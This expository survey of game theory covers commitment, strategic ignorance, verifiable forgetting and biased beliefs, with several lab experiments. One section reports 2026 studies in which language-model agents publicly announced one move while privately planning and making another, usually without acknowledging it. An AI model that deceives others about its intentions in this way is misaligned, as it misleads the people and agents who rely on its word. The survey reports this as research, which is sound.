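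The signal can matter even if Row doesn't randomise deliberately. Bagwell's argument requires Column to be completely certain of what she has done, and a small doubt is enough to undo it. Suppose the signal is wrong one time in a hundred, and Column thinks there is a 3 percent chance that Row has kept top through carelessness. After a signal of top, he now thinks it about 75 percent likely that she has kept it, so he plays right. A careful Row therefore chooses bottom and expects a payoff of 2.98. Real opponents are seldom completely certain of each other, so Bagwell's result seems a poor guide to the effects of small observation errors in practice.

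A related problem arises if Column can see Row's choice perfectly but must pay a little to look. If he is sure of what he would see, he won't pay to see it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including the duopoly in which one firm moves first, the players then get the same payoffs as if he couldn't look at all. This does not hold in every game. If looking costs Column 0.1 in the game above, then in one equilibrium Row chooses bottom 90 percent of the time, and Column looks half the time and otherwise plays left without looking. Row's expected payoff is still 3. The value of commitment also returns in the standard games if the players are only approximately rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can pay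 for a more precise signal.

### A test in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students in Berlin in 1998. The leader's payoffs, in Deutschmarks, were those of the game above multiplied by 1.6. The follower's payoffs differed from Column's but gave the same best responses. Forty students played with perfect observation, forty with a signal that was wrong 1 percent of the time, and forty with a signal that was wrong 10 percent. Half of each group were leaders. Each student played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

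In the noisy versions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. Depending on the chip, the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower had to decide before opening the envelope. With 10 percent noise, players' behavior was still changing after five rounds, so Huck and Müller ran another session with 22 students and ten rounds.

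| Version | Leaders choosing bottom, first round | Leaders choosing bottom, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect observation | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 percent noise | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 percent noise, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 percent noise, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In Bagwell's equilibrium, no leader chooses bottom and followers ignore the signal. In the experiment, followers who got a signal of bottom played right in only 16 of 212 cases. They treated the signal as the action itself, and the leaders learned to rely on this. With these payoffs, leaders in van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium choose bottom 99 percent of the time with 1 percent noise and 90 percent of the time with 10 percent noise. Leaders' choices in the last rounds were statistically compatible with both figures. Huck and Müller call this support tentative, partly because signals of top became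 too rare to show how followers responded to them.

In theory, the leader's advantage is clearest with perfect observation, but by the end leaders used that advantage less with perfect observation than with 1 percent noise. Huck and Müller think many leaders with perfect observation were bored, since only 3 of the leaders' 23 choices of top followed a bad experience with bottom.

The first rounds fit Bagwell's prediction better. Fewer than a third of leaders facing 10 percent noise began by choosing bottom, compared with three quarters of those whose choice was perfectly visible. Many real commitments happen only once, so the players have no chance to learn that the other side will believe the signal. Huck and Müller also note that their leaders had only two options, and that with more options play might settle between the two predictions.

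### Announcements that do not bind

The followers in Berlin got evidence of a move the leader had already made. An announcement of a future move is weaker evidence, because the player can still do something else. Two experiments from 2026 show how often AI agents built on language models announce one move and then make another.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games, each played once by three to five players. They chose the announcements themselves, told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and asked it to act. On average, the models departed from the announcements they had been given in 56.6 percent of cases, with rates ranging from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

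In one of the games, each player can put up to five tokens into a pool that benefits everyone, but does best by putting in nothing. GPT-5 broke about five in six announcements in this game, as it would if it always put in nothing, regardless of what it had supposedly announced. The researchers had another model read the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and it found that most models usually broke them without acknowledging it. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the models had not made the promises themselves.

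In a second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the agents write their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after reading those of the agents before it, and then chose an action. Comparing the plan, announcement and action shows whether an agent that broke its word had already planned to. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

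| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners split a bill and order cheap or expensive dishes | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| A bar is pleasant only if fewer than half go | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Fishers share a lake that can collapse | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| At least one player must volunteer or everyone loses | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Players contribute tokens to a shared pool | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
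| The lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

Across the whole table, agents broke about 49 percent of their announcements. In about four fifths of those cases, the announcement contradicted the agent's private plan, which the agent then followed. For GPT-5.2, that share was nearly 100 percent in the diners' game but only 4.5 percent in the volunteering game, because there it mostly changed its action after hearing the others.

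Whether an announcement is believable depends as much on the game as on the model making it. In the effort game, a player who expects everyone else to make the full effort does best to make it too, so an agent that announces full effort and expects to be believed has no reason to break its announcement. All three models broke few announcements in this game, and Claude broke none. In the diners' game, each diner does better with the expensive dish whatever the others order, so an announcement of the cheap dish is not very credible. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a binding promise from one diner would not give the others a reason to order the cheap dish.

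Breaking an announcement sometimes left everyone better off. Llama agents in the diners' game typically announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so each got about 3 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 2. Agents could also become more honest without cooperating more. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of that game and only 6 percent in the second, but they kept ordering the expensive dish and now announced it openly.

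Believing announcements could leave a player worse off. When one Llama agent announced first in a group with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 per round in the diners' game, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while Claude treated them as non-binding. The Berlin followers did well by trusting a signal of a completed action that was right at least nine times in ten, whereas Llama relied on statements of intention from players who gained by breaking them.

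These rates do not show how often such agents break their word in ordinary use, because the prompts in both experiments told the agents to maximize their own outcome. The private plans also may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. An agent can also make a promise it has no means of keeping, which *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines.

### Showing that one will not use an advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if the United States develops AI so powerful that its rivals fear for their survival. The rivals might attack first, even if their fear is unfounded, so the United States would gain by convincing them that it would not use the AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest compare costly signals, where the state bears a loss for something it does, with what they call foreclosure guarantees, which remove its option of attacking.

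A sacrifice cannot reassure anyone if the state loses the same amount whatever it does later. In an example with made-up numbers, each side would lose 10 in a preventive war. An aggressive United States would gain 100 from exploiting its lead, and a restrained one would gain nothing. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 110, because it also wants the chance to exploit its lead later. An aggressive government will therefore match any sacrifice that a restrained one is willing to make to prove its good intentions.

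A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but in this example it must be at least 100. With a penalty of 50, an aggressive government would promise restraint, wait, break its word and still gain 50. The usual penalty is damage to a government's reputation, which Patell and Guest doubt would be enough. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries may no longer be able to.

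They identify two further difficulties. The advantage itself changes how much a penalty matters, since a sum that is enormous today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. The people in charge can also change, or change their minds once they have the power, so good intentions now may be weak evidence of later behavior.

The United States could instead give something valuable to a third party, which would return it only if the United States kept its promise. But once the United States got it back, it would be free to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping a large number of AI chips indefinitely in a country that the United States does not control. The United States could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after an attack. Agreeing on how many chips are enough would still be hard, and an aggressive United States might try to take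 them back by force.

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid the question of price. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. Rivals would then be completely reassured, if they could be confident that the guarantee was real. Patell and Guest find several obstacles to this:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably.
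- Rivals would have to check the systems they know about and also satisfy themselves that there are no secret ones.
- Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A rival would need to know that nobody had altered the model since the inspection.
- AI that does only harmless-looking research may still produce inventions that are useful as weapons.
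- A restricted system might help to build an unrestricted successor. Preventing this would mean fixing some of the goals of future systems in advance, which would make mistakes harder to correct and could entrench bad principles as easily as good ones.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since rivals would otherwise worry about the rest. Each side would also have a reason to deceive the weapons, the owner by faking an attack and the enemy by hiding one. A weapon that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace would be easier to build and check, because it only needs to determine its location. A mechanism could also automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, after an American first strike, but a false alarm could then be disastrous.

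Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not fully reassure rivals who were sure both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it against them. But rivals are more likely to be unsure of both, and then partial reassurance may be enough. If a rival would lose 10 from a preventive war and 100 from an American attack, it does better to hold back as long as it thinks the chance of that attack is below 10 percent. Measures that lowered its estimate from 15 percent to 8 would prevent the war, although the rival would still not fully trust the United States. But some measures could have the opposite effect. New rules for secret weapons programmes, for example, might convince a rival that AI weapons were closer than it had thought.

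## Choosing not to know

A leader gains from moving first only if the follower sees her move, so a follower can sometimes take that advantage away by refusing to look. This is strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because others will act differently if they know about one's ignorance.

*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) studies a game in which a proposer and a responder divide 100 points. The proposer demands a whole number of points, and then the responder does the same. If the demands total 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. A responder who sees the proposer's demand does best to ask for whatever is left, so the proposer can demand 99 and the responder will settle for 1.

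Now suppose the responder makes himself unable to see her demand, and she can see that he has done so. He can no longer fit his demand to hers, so the game is equivalent to one in which they move at the same time. Any two demands that add up to 100 are then an equilibrium, even 99 and 1, but an even split is the natural one to expect. If she expects him to demand 50, she gets 50 by demanding 50 and nothing by demanding more. His payoff rises from 1 to 50 because she can no longer exploit his ability to adjust.

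This works only if she has reason to believe that he won't look. If she can't tell whether he will, her demand doesn't depend on his choice, and he does at least as well by looking, whatever she has demanded. She can work that out, so she demands 99. She doesn't have to be certain, though. Suppose she thinks he will look with probability r and otherwise demand 50. Demanding 99 then gives her 99r on average, which is more than 50 only if r is above about 0.505.

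*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a firm that sees its competitor's output before choosing its own. If the price is 1 minus the total output and production costs nothing, two firms that choose at the same time earn 1/9 each. A follower that sees the leader's output earns only 1/16, because the leader produces more and the follower's best response is to produce less. The follower would be better off if it could ignore what it has seen, but the leader knows it won't. For the same reason, an agent that could predict its opponent by simulating it may do better not to.

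### Knowing, and being known to know

A player can also lose by knowing a fact about the world. Suppose a coin lies under a cup. Row calls heads or tails aloud, and then Column makes his own call. If the calls match, each gets 2. If they differ, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

If neither player has seen the coin, Column does best to call the opposite of Row, and each expects 3. If Row has looked and Column knows it, he expects her to be right, so he copies her and they get 2 each. Row therefore gets 1 less than she could expect if she hadn't looked under the cup. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, cite Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) for the general point that players may prefer to give up relevant information because doing so would raise their equilibrium payoff.

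In *The positive value of information* (1991), Neyman objects that this compares two different games. Row knows more in one than in the other, but what Column knows about Row also differs. Neyman argues that both situations belong in one larger game, where players may be unsure what the others know. He proves that if one player's information improves in such a game and nobody else's does, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

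In the coin game, suppose Column thinks Row has looked with probability s and calls at random if she hasn't. Her call is then wrong with probability (1 − s)/2, so he expects 3(1 − s) from making the opposite call and 2 from copying her. He makes the opposite call if s is below 1/3.

| Column's estimate of the chance that Row has looked | Row's payoff if she has looked | Row's expected payoff if she has not |
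|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 6 | 3 |
| Above 1/3 | 2 | 2 |

Whatever Column believes, Row does at least as well if she has looked as if she hasn't. She loses when he thinks the probability that she has looked is above 1/3, even if she hasn't.

Neyman's argument explains where the harm comes from, but strategic ignorance can still be useful because a player often cannot learn something without others finding out. If Column is watching the cup, Row can either look and have him know it, which gives her 2, or visibly not look, which gives her 3. But the argument does imply that a player does best by knowing while seeming not to, so other players have reason to doubt anyone who claims ignorance.

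### Games in which information always helps

In a two-player zero-sum game, learning something cannot make a player worse off, even if her opponent knows she has learned it. The proof reverses the one for giving up actions. She can still use all her old strategies by ignoring what she has learned, so the highest payoff she can guarantee herself cannot fall.

A player can lose by learning something if her opponent learns it too. Lehrer and Rosenberg's *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (2003) gives an example. Row chooses top or bottom, Column chooses left or right, and a fair coin decides which of two games they are playing. In one game, Row wins 1 from Column only if they play top and left. In the other, she wins 1 if they play either top and left or bottom and right.

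- If neither knows which game it is, Row expects 1/3.
- If both know, Column always plays right in the first game and Row gets nothing there. The second game is worth 1/2 to her, so she expects 1/4 overall.
- If only Row knows, she can play top in the first game and bottom in the second. She then wins half the time whatever Column does, so she expects 1/2.

Information is also safe when the players agree on what would be best. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) covers games in which, given the players' information, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for everyone as any other. It proves that some equilibrium gives these payoffs, and that no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. The players might still end up in a worse equilibrium, like two hunters who both hunt hare when they could share a stag.

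Bassan and colleagues also show that if a set of possible payoffs has no outcome that is best for everyone, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. The coin game has no outcome that is best for everyone because each player would most like to be the only one who is right.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, some very small change in what players can observe gives a player slightly more information and a slightly lower payoff, unless one restricts in advance which changes count. This happens because an observation can usually get better or worse in several ways, and the change that adds information fastest is seldom exactly the one that raises the payoff fastest. When the two differ, some other change adds information but lowers the payoff.

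The same geometry can apply to a person deciding alone, which makes this result less alarming than it sounds. Someone who gets a much better view of something irrelevant and a slightly worse view of something important has more information in total, but will make worse decisions. This doesn't contradict the theorem that free information never hurts a lone decider, which concerns information added to what the person already has.

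### Refusing to see a demand

Poulsen and Roos tested the division game on 254 students in Copenhagen, who played for money. Each student kept the same role for 15 rounds and faced a randomly chosen opponent in each round. In the main version, the responder first decided whether to see the proposer's demand, and the proposer learned his decision before making her demand. In a second version, she knew that he had decided but not what he had chosen.

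When proposers could see whether responders chose to look, fewer than 40 percent of responders refused to look in the first round, but more than 85 percent refused by the end. When proposers could not see this choice, only 18 percent refused on average, and most responders chose to look, the better option, from the start. The table gives average demands and earnings over all rounds.

| | Proposer's demand | Proposer's earnings | Responder's earnings |
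|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer knows that the responder won't look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Proposer knows that the responder will look | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Proposer can't tell, and the responder doesn't look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Proposer can't tell, and the responder looks | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Responders gained about 15 points by refusing to look at the demand when proposers could see the refusal, and lost about 12 when proposers could not. The gain was much smaller than the 49 points that theory predicts, because proposers who knew that the responder would look demanded 63 points on average, not 99. They had good reason to demand less, since in a further version, where responders always saw the demand, about 70 percent of those who faced a demand of 80 asked for more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing. Responders' willingness to risk getting nothing already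 protected them to some extent.

The responder's ignorance hardly changed the proposer's earnings, because she demanded less but the two players less often ended up with nothing. Together they earned 92 of the 100 points when the responder had visibly refused to look, and 77 when he had chosen to look.

Responders seem to have learned to refuse information mainly from experience, since those who had earned more from refusing were more likely to refuse again. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2008), an earlier version of the study, suggests that students arrived with a habit of treating information as good and had to unlearn it. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber found a similar habit in experiments where participants tried to predict how well uninformed people would perform. In one experiment, most participants hired informed agents to help them, although uninformed agents would have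 earned them more. Someone who gets only one chance to refuse information may therefore fail to take it.

### Ignorance as an excuse

In Copenhagen, ignorance helped because it changed what the proposer could gain from a large demand. It can also help by changing how people judge an offer. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports an experiment in which 592 participants in Cologne each played one round of a game where the proposer might not know what her offer was worth to the responder.

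The proposer makes one of two offers, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. Offer A always pays her €6, and offer B pays her less. Half the time, offer A is also better for the responder. The other half, their interests conflict, because offer A pays him only €1 while offer B would give them nearly equal amounts. The responder always knows which case they are in. The table shows how often responders accepted offer A when their interests conflicted with the proposer's.

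| What the responder knew about the proposer | Accepted offer A |
|---|---|
| The experimenters had informed her | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| The experimenters had kept her ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| She had chosen to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| She had chosen not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| She had tried to find out and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| She was ignorant, but she might have tried to find out and failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |

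Responders were most forgiving when the proposer couldn't help being ignorant. Conrads and Irlenbusch had expected responders to treat chosen ignorance as harshly as knowledge, but responders seem to have been somewhat more lenient towards it. The gap between 58 and 40 percent could easily be due to chance in such small groups, and the evidence for the gap between 68 and 40 percent is only slightly stronger. Answers to a hypothetical question also suggest that responders were more lenient towards chosen ignorance. Of the 35 responders whose proposer had chosen to find out, 14 accepted offer A, and 21 said they would have accepted it from a proposer who had chosen not to find out.

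About a quarter of the proposers who had a visible choice chose ignorance, though it is less clear that they earned more by doing so. When interests conflicted, responders accepted offer A from ignorant proposers in 7 of 12 cases, so it earned those proposers an average of €3.50. An informed proposer could have switched to offer B, which responders in the first two versions always accepted. Ignorance was therefore better only if offer B paid the proposer less than €3.50, or less than about €4.10 if she could plausibly claim to have tried to find out.

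The Cologne responders gave up money to punish what they saw as bad intentions, and a proposer's ignorance made those intentions look less bad. Conrads and Irlenbusch take the results as support for Schelling's view that ignorance can strengthen a bargainer. But Schelling's reasoning applies to people who care only about their own payoffs, and who would therefore accept €1 from any proposer, informed or not.

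### Not knowing which game, or when it ends

A player may also gain by not knowing how tempting it would be to take advantage of someone. Suppose Column can invest in a venture with Row or stay out, which leaves both with 0. If he invests and she shares the returns, she gets 4 and he gets 2. If she grabs them, he loses 3 and she gets either 2 or 5, with equal chances. If Row knows which it is, she will grab when grabbing pays 5. Column would then lose 0.5 on average by investing, so he stays out and Row gets nothing. If Column can see that Row doesn't know, he can expect her to share, because grabbing is worth only 3.5 to her on average. He therefore invests, and she gets 4.

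Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, tested whether people understand when knowing less can help them. Participants in pairs saw two possible games, and each chose whether to learn, at no cost, which one they would play. The other player heard about the choice before the game began. In some pairs of games the players had common interests, in some they had conflicting interests, and in some there was one game of each kind. In all three cases, participants recognized that giving up information could lead the other player to cooperate more. Their choices were in line with what theory predicts for rational players.

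Players may also do better not knowing when a repeated game will end. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a known last round gives both players a reason to defect throughout. A known last step would likewise rule out gradual disarmament, so Deng and Conitzer leave its end to chance. In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* (2019), Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues let each of 384 students in Jena choose whether to learn how many rounds their game would last. Before choosing, the students knew only that it would last between 7 and 17 rounds. They played twice, with different partners.

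On average, 22 percent of players chose not to know how long the game would last. When neither player knew, cooperation fell from 33 percent of choices in the second-to-last round to 30 percent in the last. When both knew, it fell from 38 percent to 14 percent. Uninformed pairs also cooperated more in the first round, but from about the fifth round on they cooperated somewhat less than informed pairs, perhaps because they feared that any round might be the last. Over the whole game, they earned no more than informed pairs.

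Bruttel and colleagues had hoped that choosing ignorance would also signal good intentions, but they found little evidence of this. In the first round, ignorant players who knew that their partner had also chosen ignorance cooperated no more than those who didn't know. The choice may simply have appealed to more trusting people. Both players had chosen ignorance in very few pairs, so the experiment is a weak test of the signal. In theory, ignorance should also have less effect here than in Deng and Conitzer's scheme. Everyone knew that the game could not go beyond round 17, so the argument for defecting throughout still applied.

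### How ignorance might evolve

People don't need to understand strategic ignorance for it to spread. *The evolution of strategic ignorance in strategic interaction* (Schmid and Hilbe, 2021) uses two simple models to show how it can evolve among individuals who pursue only their own payoffs. The Copenhagen earnings suggest that its spread depends on whether proposers can tell which responders look. Suppose that some responders always look, others never do, and whichever group earns more grows. If proposers can tell the groups apart, those who never look earn 46 points against 31 and take over. If proposers can't, those who never look earn 21 against 34 and die out.

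A related trait is how strongly an individual responds to success. *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* (2026), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes models by Marta Couto, Fernando Santos and Christian Hilbe. In these models, individuals learn how to play a game while their sensitivity to payoffs evolves over a longer period. Less sensitive individuals learn more erratically and are less likely to adopt whatever seems to be working.

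The effect depends on the game. In the snowdrift game, whose payoffs are ordered like those of Chicken, each of two people would prefer the other to do a necessary job, but would rather do it than see it left undone. In the release's example of a shared office kitchen, a colleague who barely notices the benefit of a clean kitchen cleans it less often, so the more sensitive colleagues end up doing the work. In most snowdrift games, sensitivity evolves up to a certain level and then stops. When individuals decide whether to give something up to help someone else, sensitivity almost always keeps rising, because sensitive individuals learn to give less and so get higher payoffs. In coordination games, a population can split into a group that becomes ever more sensitive and one that becomes less so.

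### Proving that one has forgotten

In *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues write that standard economic models leave no room for deliberate ignorance, because anyone could look at free information in private and use it perfectly. A player who wants to benefit from ignorance must therefore convince others that she hasn't looked or, if she already has the information, that she has lost it.

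*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) asks what players could gain if they could verifiably forget. In one example, credited to Wei Dai, a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay for the product is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1.

1. Suppose the shopkeeper remembers the customer. A purchase on the first day would reveal that the customer is willing to pay a lot, and the price would then go up.
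2. The customer foresees this and is reluctant to buy. In equilibrium the shopkeeper charges only 0.3 on the first day, and only customers who would pay at least 0.6 buy.
3. On the second day the shopkeeper charges 0.6 to those who bought and 0.3 to those who didn't. Customers in the top 40 percent pay 0.9 over the two days, and the next 30 percent pay 0.3, so the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average.
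4. Suppose instead that the shopkeeper will forget the first day, and the customer knows it. The shopkeeper charges 0.5 each day, half of all customers buy on both days, and average earnings are 0.5.

Forgetting raises the shopkeeper's earnings by a ninth, but pretending to forget would raise them further. A shopkeeper who secretly remembered could offer a price of 0.25 on the second day to customers who hadn't bought at 0.5. Half of them would accept, and average earnings would rise to about 0.56. Customers who suspected this would go back to hiding what they were willing to pay, so forgetting works only if customers can verify it.

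People can't offer such proof, but Schlegel and Sun think AI agents could. An agent can run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents. The agent can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. If that program deletes what the agent has learned, others can rely on the deletion.

This could make secrets easier to sell. A buyer can't judge a secret without seeing it, but after seeing it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. If the buyer's agent inspects the secret inside the sealed area and forgets it unless there is a deal, the seller can safely show it. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) argues that the hardware suits this purpose better than purely cryptographic methods, which tend to be inefficient, leak part of the secret, require trust in other parties or rely on mostly theoretical techniques.

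The hardware is not perfectly secure. Schlegel and Sun point out that attackers have inferred the contents of sealed areas from the timing of operations and patterns of memory use. The agents also need a way to tell whether a guarantee is real. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), some agents read only a statement that the system will erase their messages if they reach no deal, while others also get a tool to check that the environment is genuine.

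Forgetting sometimes helps only if a whole group does it. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang extorts money from one business after another and kills owners who offer too little, to frighten the rest. If one owner forgets what the gang has done, the gang still has a reason to kill him as a warning to the others. But if all the owners visibly lose the ability to remember, killing no longer frightens anyone, and the gang accepts low offers.

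### A seller who ignores her rivals

Ignoring information doesn't help a player if the other players have no reason to respond to that choice. Some economists have suggested that sellers could earn more if their pricing software ignored competitors' prices, because prices might then drift up towards the level sellers would choose if they colluded. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, test this idea in a model where sellers repeatedly set prices and estimate demand from their own noisy sales, either taking competitors' prices into account (informed sellers) or ignoring them (oblivious sellers).

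In one simulated market, two sellers would each charge about 1.56 in equilibrium and earn about 2.44 per period. If they colluded, they would each charge about 2.08 and earn about 2.60. When both are oblivious and experiment only moderately with their prices, they may end up near either price or somewhere in between, depending on chance.

Wu and Zeevi argue that sellers can't rely on the high prices. A seller who varies her price much more than the others learns to price well, while the others generally keep losing revenue. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more. If they all keep experimenting heavily, prices settle at the competitive level, and the experiments themselves reduce revenue.

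If at least one seller is informed, prices also settle at the competitive level. The informed seller can then experiment less and earn the full competitive revenue, while an oblivious seller must keep experimenting and earns less. Being informed is therefore the better choice whatever the other seller does. Wu and Zeevi prove this for a market in which demand changes in proportion to prices, and their simulations with two other learning methods gave similar results.

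The responder in Copenhagen gained because the proposer saw that he wouldn't look and lowered her demand. An oblivious seller gets no such concession, because an informed rival ends up charging the competitive price whether or not she watches that rival. Her software also treats the effects of the rival's price changes as random noise in her own sales, which is closer to holding a false belief about the market than to lacking a fact.

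## Distorted beliefs and less accurate predictions

A player who refuses information knows that he is missing something, and his beliefs can still be right on average. The Copenhagen responders who wouldn't look at the demand were right to expect an even split. A player with a distorted belief is confident of something false, and does what would be best if it were true. Someone deciding alone can never gain from this, but a player in a game can, because the false belief leads him to act in a way he would otherwise avoid, and the other players adjust to it.

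In the earlier example, two firms choose their outputs at the same time, the price is 1 minus total output, and there are no costs. With accurate beliefs, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If firm 1 is convinced, whatever the evidence, that firm 2 will produce nothing, it produces 1/2, the best output for a firm alone in the market. Firm 2 knows about this conviction, so it produces 1/4. The price is then 1/4, and firm 1 earns 1/8, which is half of what it expected but more than the 1/9 it earns with accurate beliefs. Firm 2's profit falls to 1/16.

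These are the payoffs of a leader and a follower, although neither firm has moved first. If firm 1 had accurate beliefs, it could announce an output of 1/2, but firm 2 would have no reason to believe it, because firm 1 would rather produce 3/8 if firm 2 produced 1/4. Firm 1's delusion removes this incentive to produce less.

Overconfidence works the same way in Chicken. If Row is certain that Column will swerve, she goes straight. If Column knows that she is certain, Column's best move is to swerve, which makes her belief true.

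### Biased-belief equilibrium

In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) ask which distorted beliefs could last if players with more profitable distortions kept appearing. They describe a player's bias by a function ψ, where the player believes the opponent's strategy is ψ(s) when it is really s. An accurate player has ψ(s) = s. A "blind" player, like firm 1, has the same belief whatever the opponent does.

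An equilibrium gives each player a bias function and a strategy, and it must meet two conditions:

1. Each player's strategy is a best response to what that player believes the other is doing. So s₁ is a best response to ψ₁(s₂), and s₂ to ψ₂(s₁).
2. Neither player could get a higher real payoff by having a different bias function. The comparison allows for the other player's response, since a new bias leads to a new pair of strategies that must again satisfy the first condition.

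A new bias may lead to several such pairs. The main version of the definition requires at least one plausible pair in which the new bias doesn't make the player better off. A pair is plausible, roughly, if the other player doesn't change his behavior unless he perceives a change. Biases must also be monotone. If the opponent raises his action, the player may misjudge by how much but can't think that the opponent has lowered it. Heller and Winter show that if they drop either restriction, almost any outcome is possible in large classes of games, as long as nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy and each player gets more than a certain minimum.

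Two accurate firms fail the second condition, because either would gain by believing that its rival will produce nothing. But the usual outputs of 1/3 can still be an equilibrium if each firm blindly believes that the other will produce 1/3. Both beliefs are then true, and neither firm can profit from a new bias because the other wouldn't react to it. One blind firm and one accurate firm can also form an equilibrium, in which the blind firm gets the leader's payoff above and the accurate firm gets the follower's. Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium of this kind, in which the blind player gets the most she could by committing to a strategy that isn't strictly dominated.

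Biases can also make both players better off. In one of their examples, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street of length 1, with customers spread evenly along it. Each customer buys one item from the shop where the price plus the distance is lower. A shop that charges p while its rival charges q serves a share (1 + q − p)/2 of the customers. Its best price is (1 + q)/2 when q is below 3. With accurate beliefs, each shop charges 1 and earns 1/2.

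Now suppose that each shop exaggerates how far its rival's price is from 1. It perceives a price of q as 2q − 1 if q is between 0.5 and 2, as 3 if q is higher, and as 0 if q is lower. The best response to 2q − 1 is q, so a biased shop matches its rival's real price. Both can then charge 2, each believing that the other charges 3. They earn 1 each, twice as much as before, at their customers' expense.

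If one shop's beliefs became accurate, it would cut its price to 1.5, which would earn it 1.125 if the other stayed at 2. But the other would match the cut, and the first would cut again, until both charged 1 and earned 1/2. No other bias would earn the shop more than 1 either. Any price p between 0.5 and 2 earns p/2 once the rival has matched it, which is less than 1, and prices outside that range also earn less than 1.

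If one shop is more optimistic than the other, it charges more and earns less than its rival, although its optimism helps keep both prices up.

### Which biases help in which games

Heller and Winter label actions so that a higher action by one player always helps the other. In the duopoly, for example, a higher action means producing less. The predicted bias then depends on how each player's best response changes when the other's action rises.

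| Best responses to a higher action | Examples | Predicted bias |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise | Price competition, hunting stag or hare | Wishful thinking |
| Both fall | Quantity competition, Chicken | Wishful thinking |
| One rises and one falls | One firm sets its price and the other its quantity | Pessimism |

Wishful thinking here means believing that the other player's action is better for oneself than it is. When each player's best response rises with the other's action, an optimist chooses a higher action, and the other player follows. When both best responses fall, an optimist chooses a lower action, and the other player compensates by choosing a higher one. When one rises and the other falls, pessimism is useful instead. The player whose best response rises underestimates the other's action and lowers her own, which leads him to raise his. He also underestimates her action and so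 raises his own, which leads her to raise hers.

In the quantity game, optimism helps a firm if its rival is realistic but hurts both firms if both are optimistic. If each firm thinks the other produces 0.2 less than it really does, both produce 0.4 and earn 0.08 each, compared with 0.11 each if both were accurate. The firms' total profit is higher in the Nash equilibrium than in any other biased-belief equilibrium of this game.

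Mutual overconfidence can also persist in Chicken. With the payoffs of Row and Column's game, suppose each player goes straight 40 percent of the time but believes the other does so only 25 percent of the time. Given that belief, swerving and going straight seem equally good, so each is willing to randomise. Each expects 2.5, as in the ordinary mixed equilibrium, but they crash 16 percent of the time and average only 1.72 each.

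Neither player can easily escape if both also overreact to any sign of softness and overlook any increase in aggression. If Row saw the true odds, she would swerve every time, and Column would notice and always go straight, leaving her with a payoff of 1. If she instead always went straight, he might not notice the change and would go on as before, and she would again get 1.

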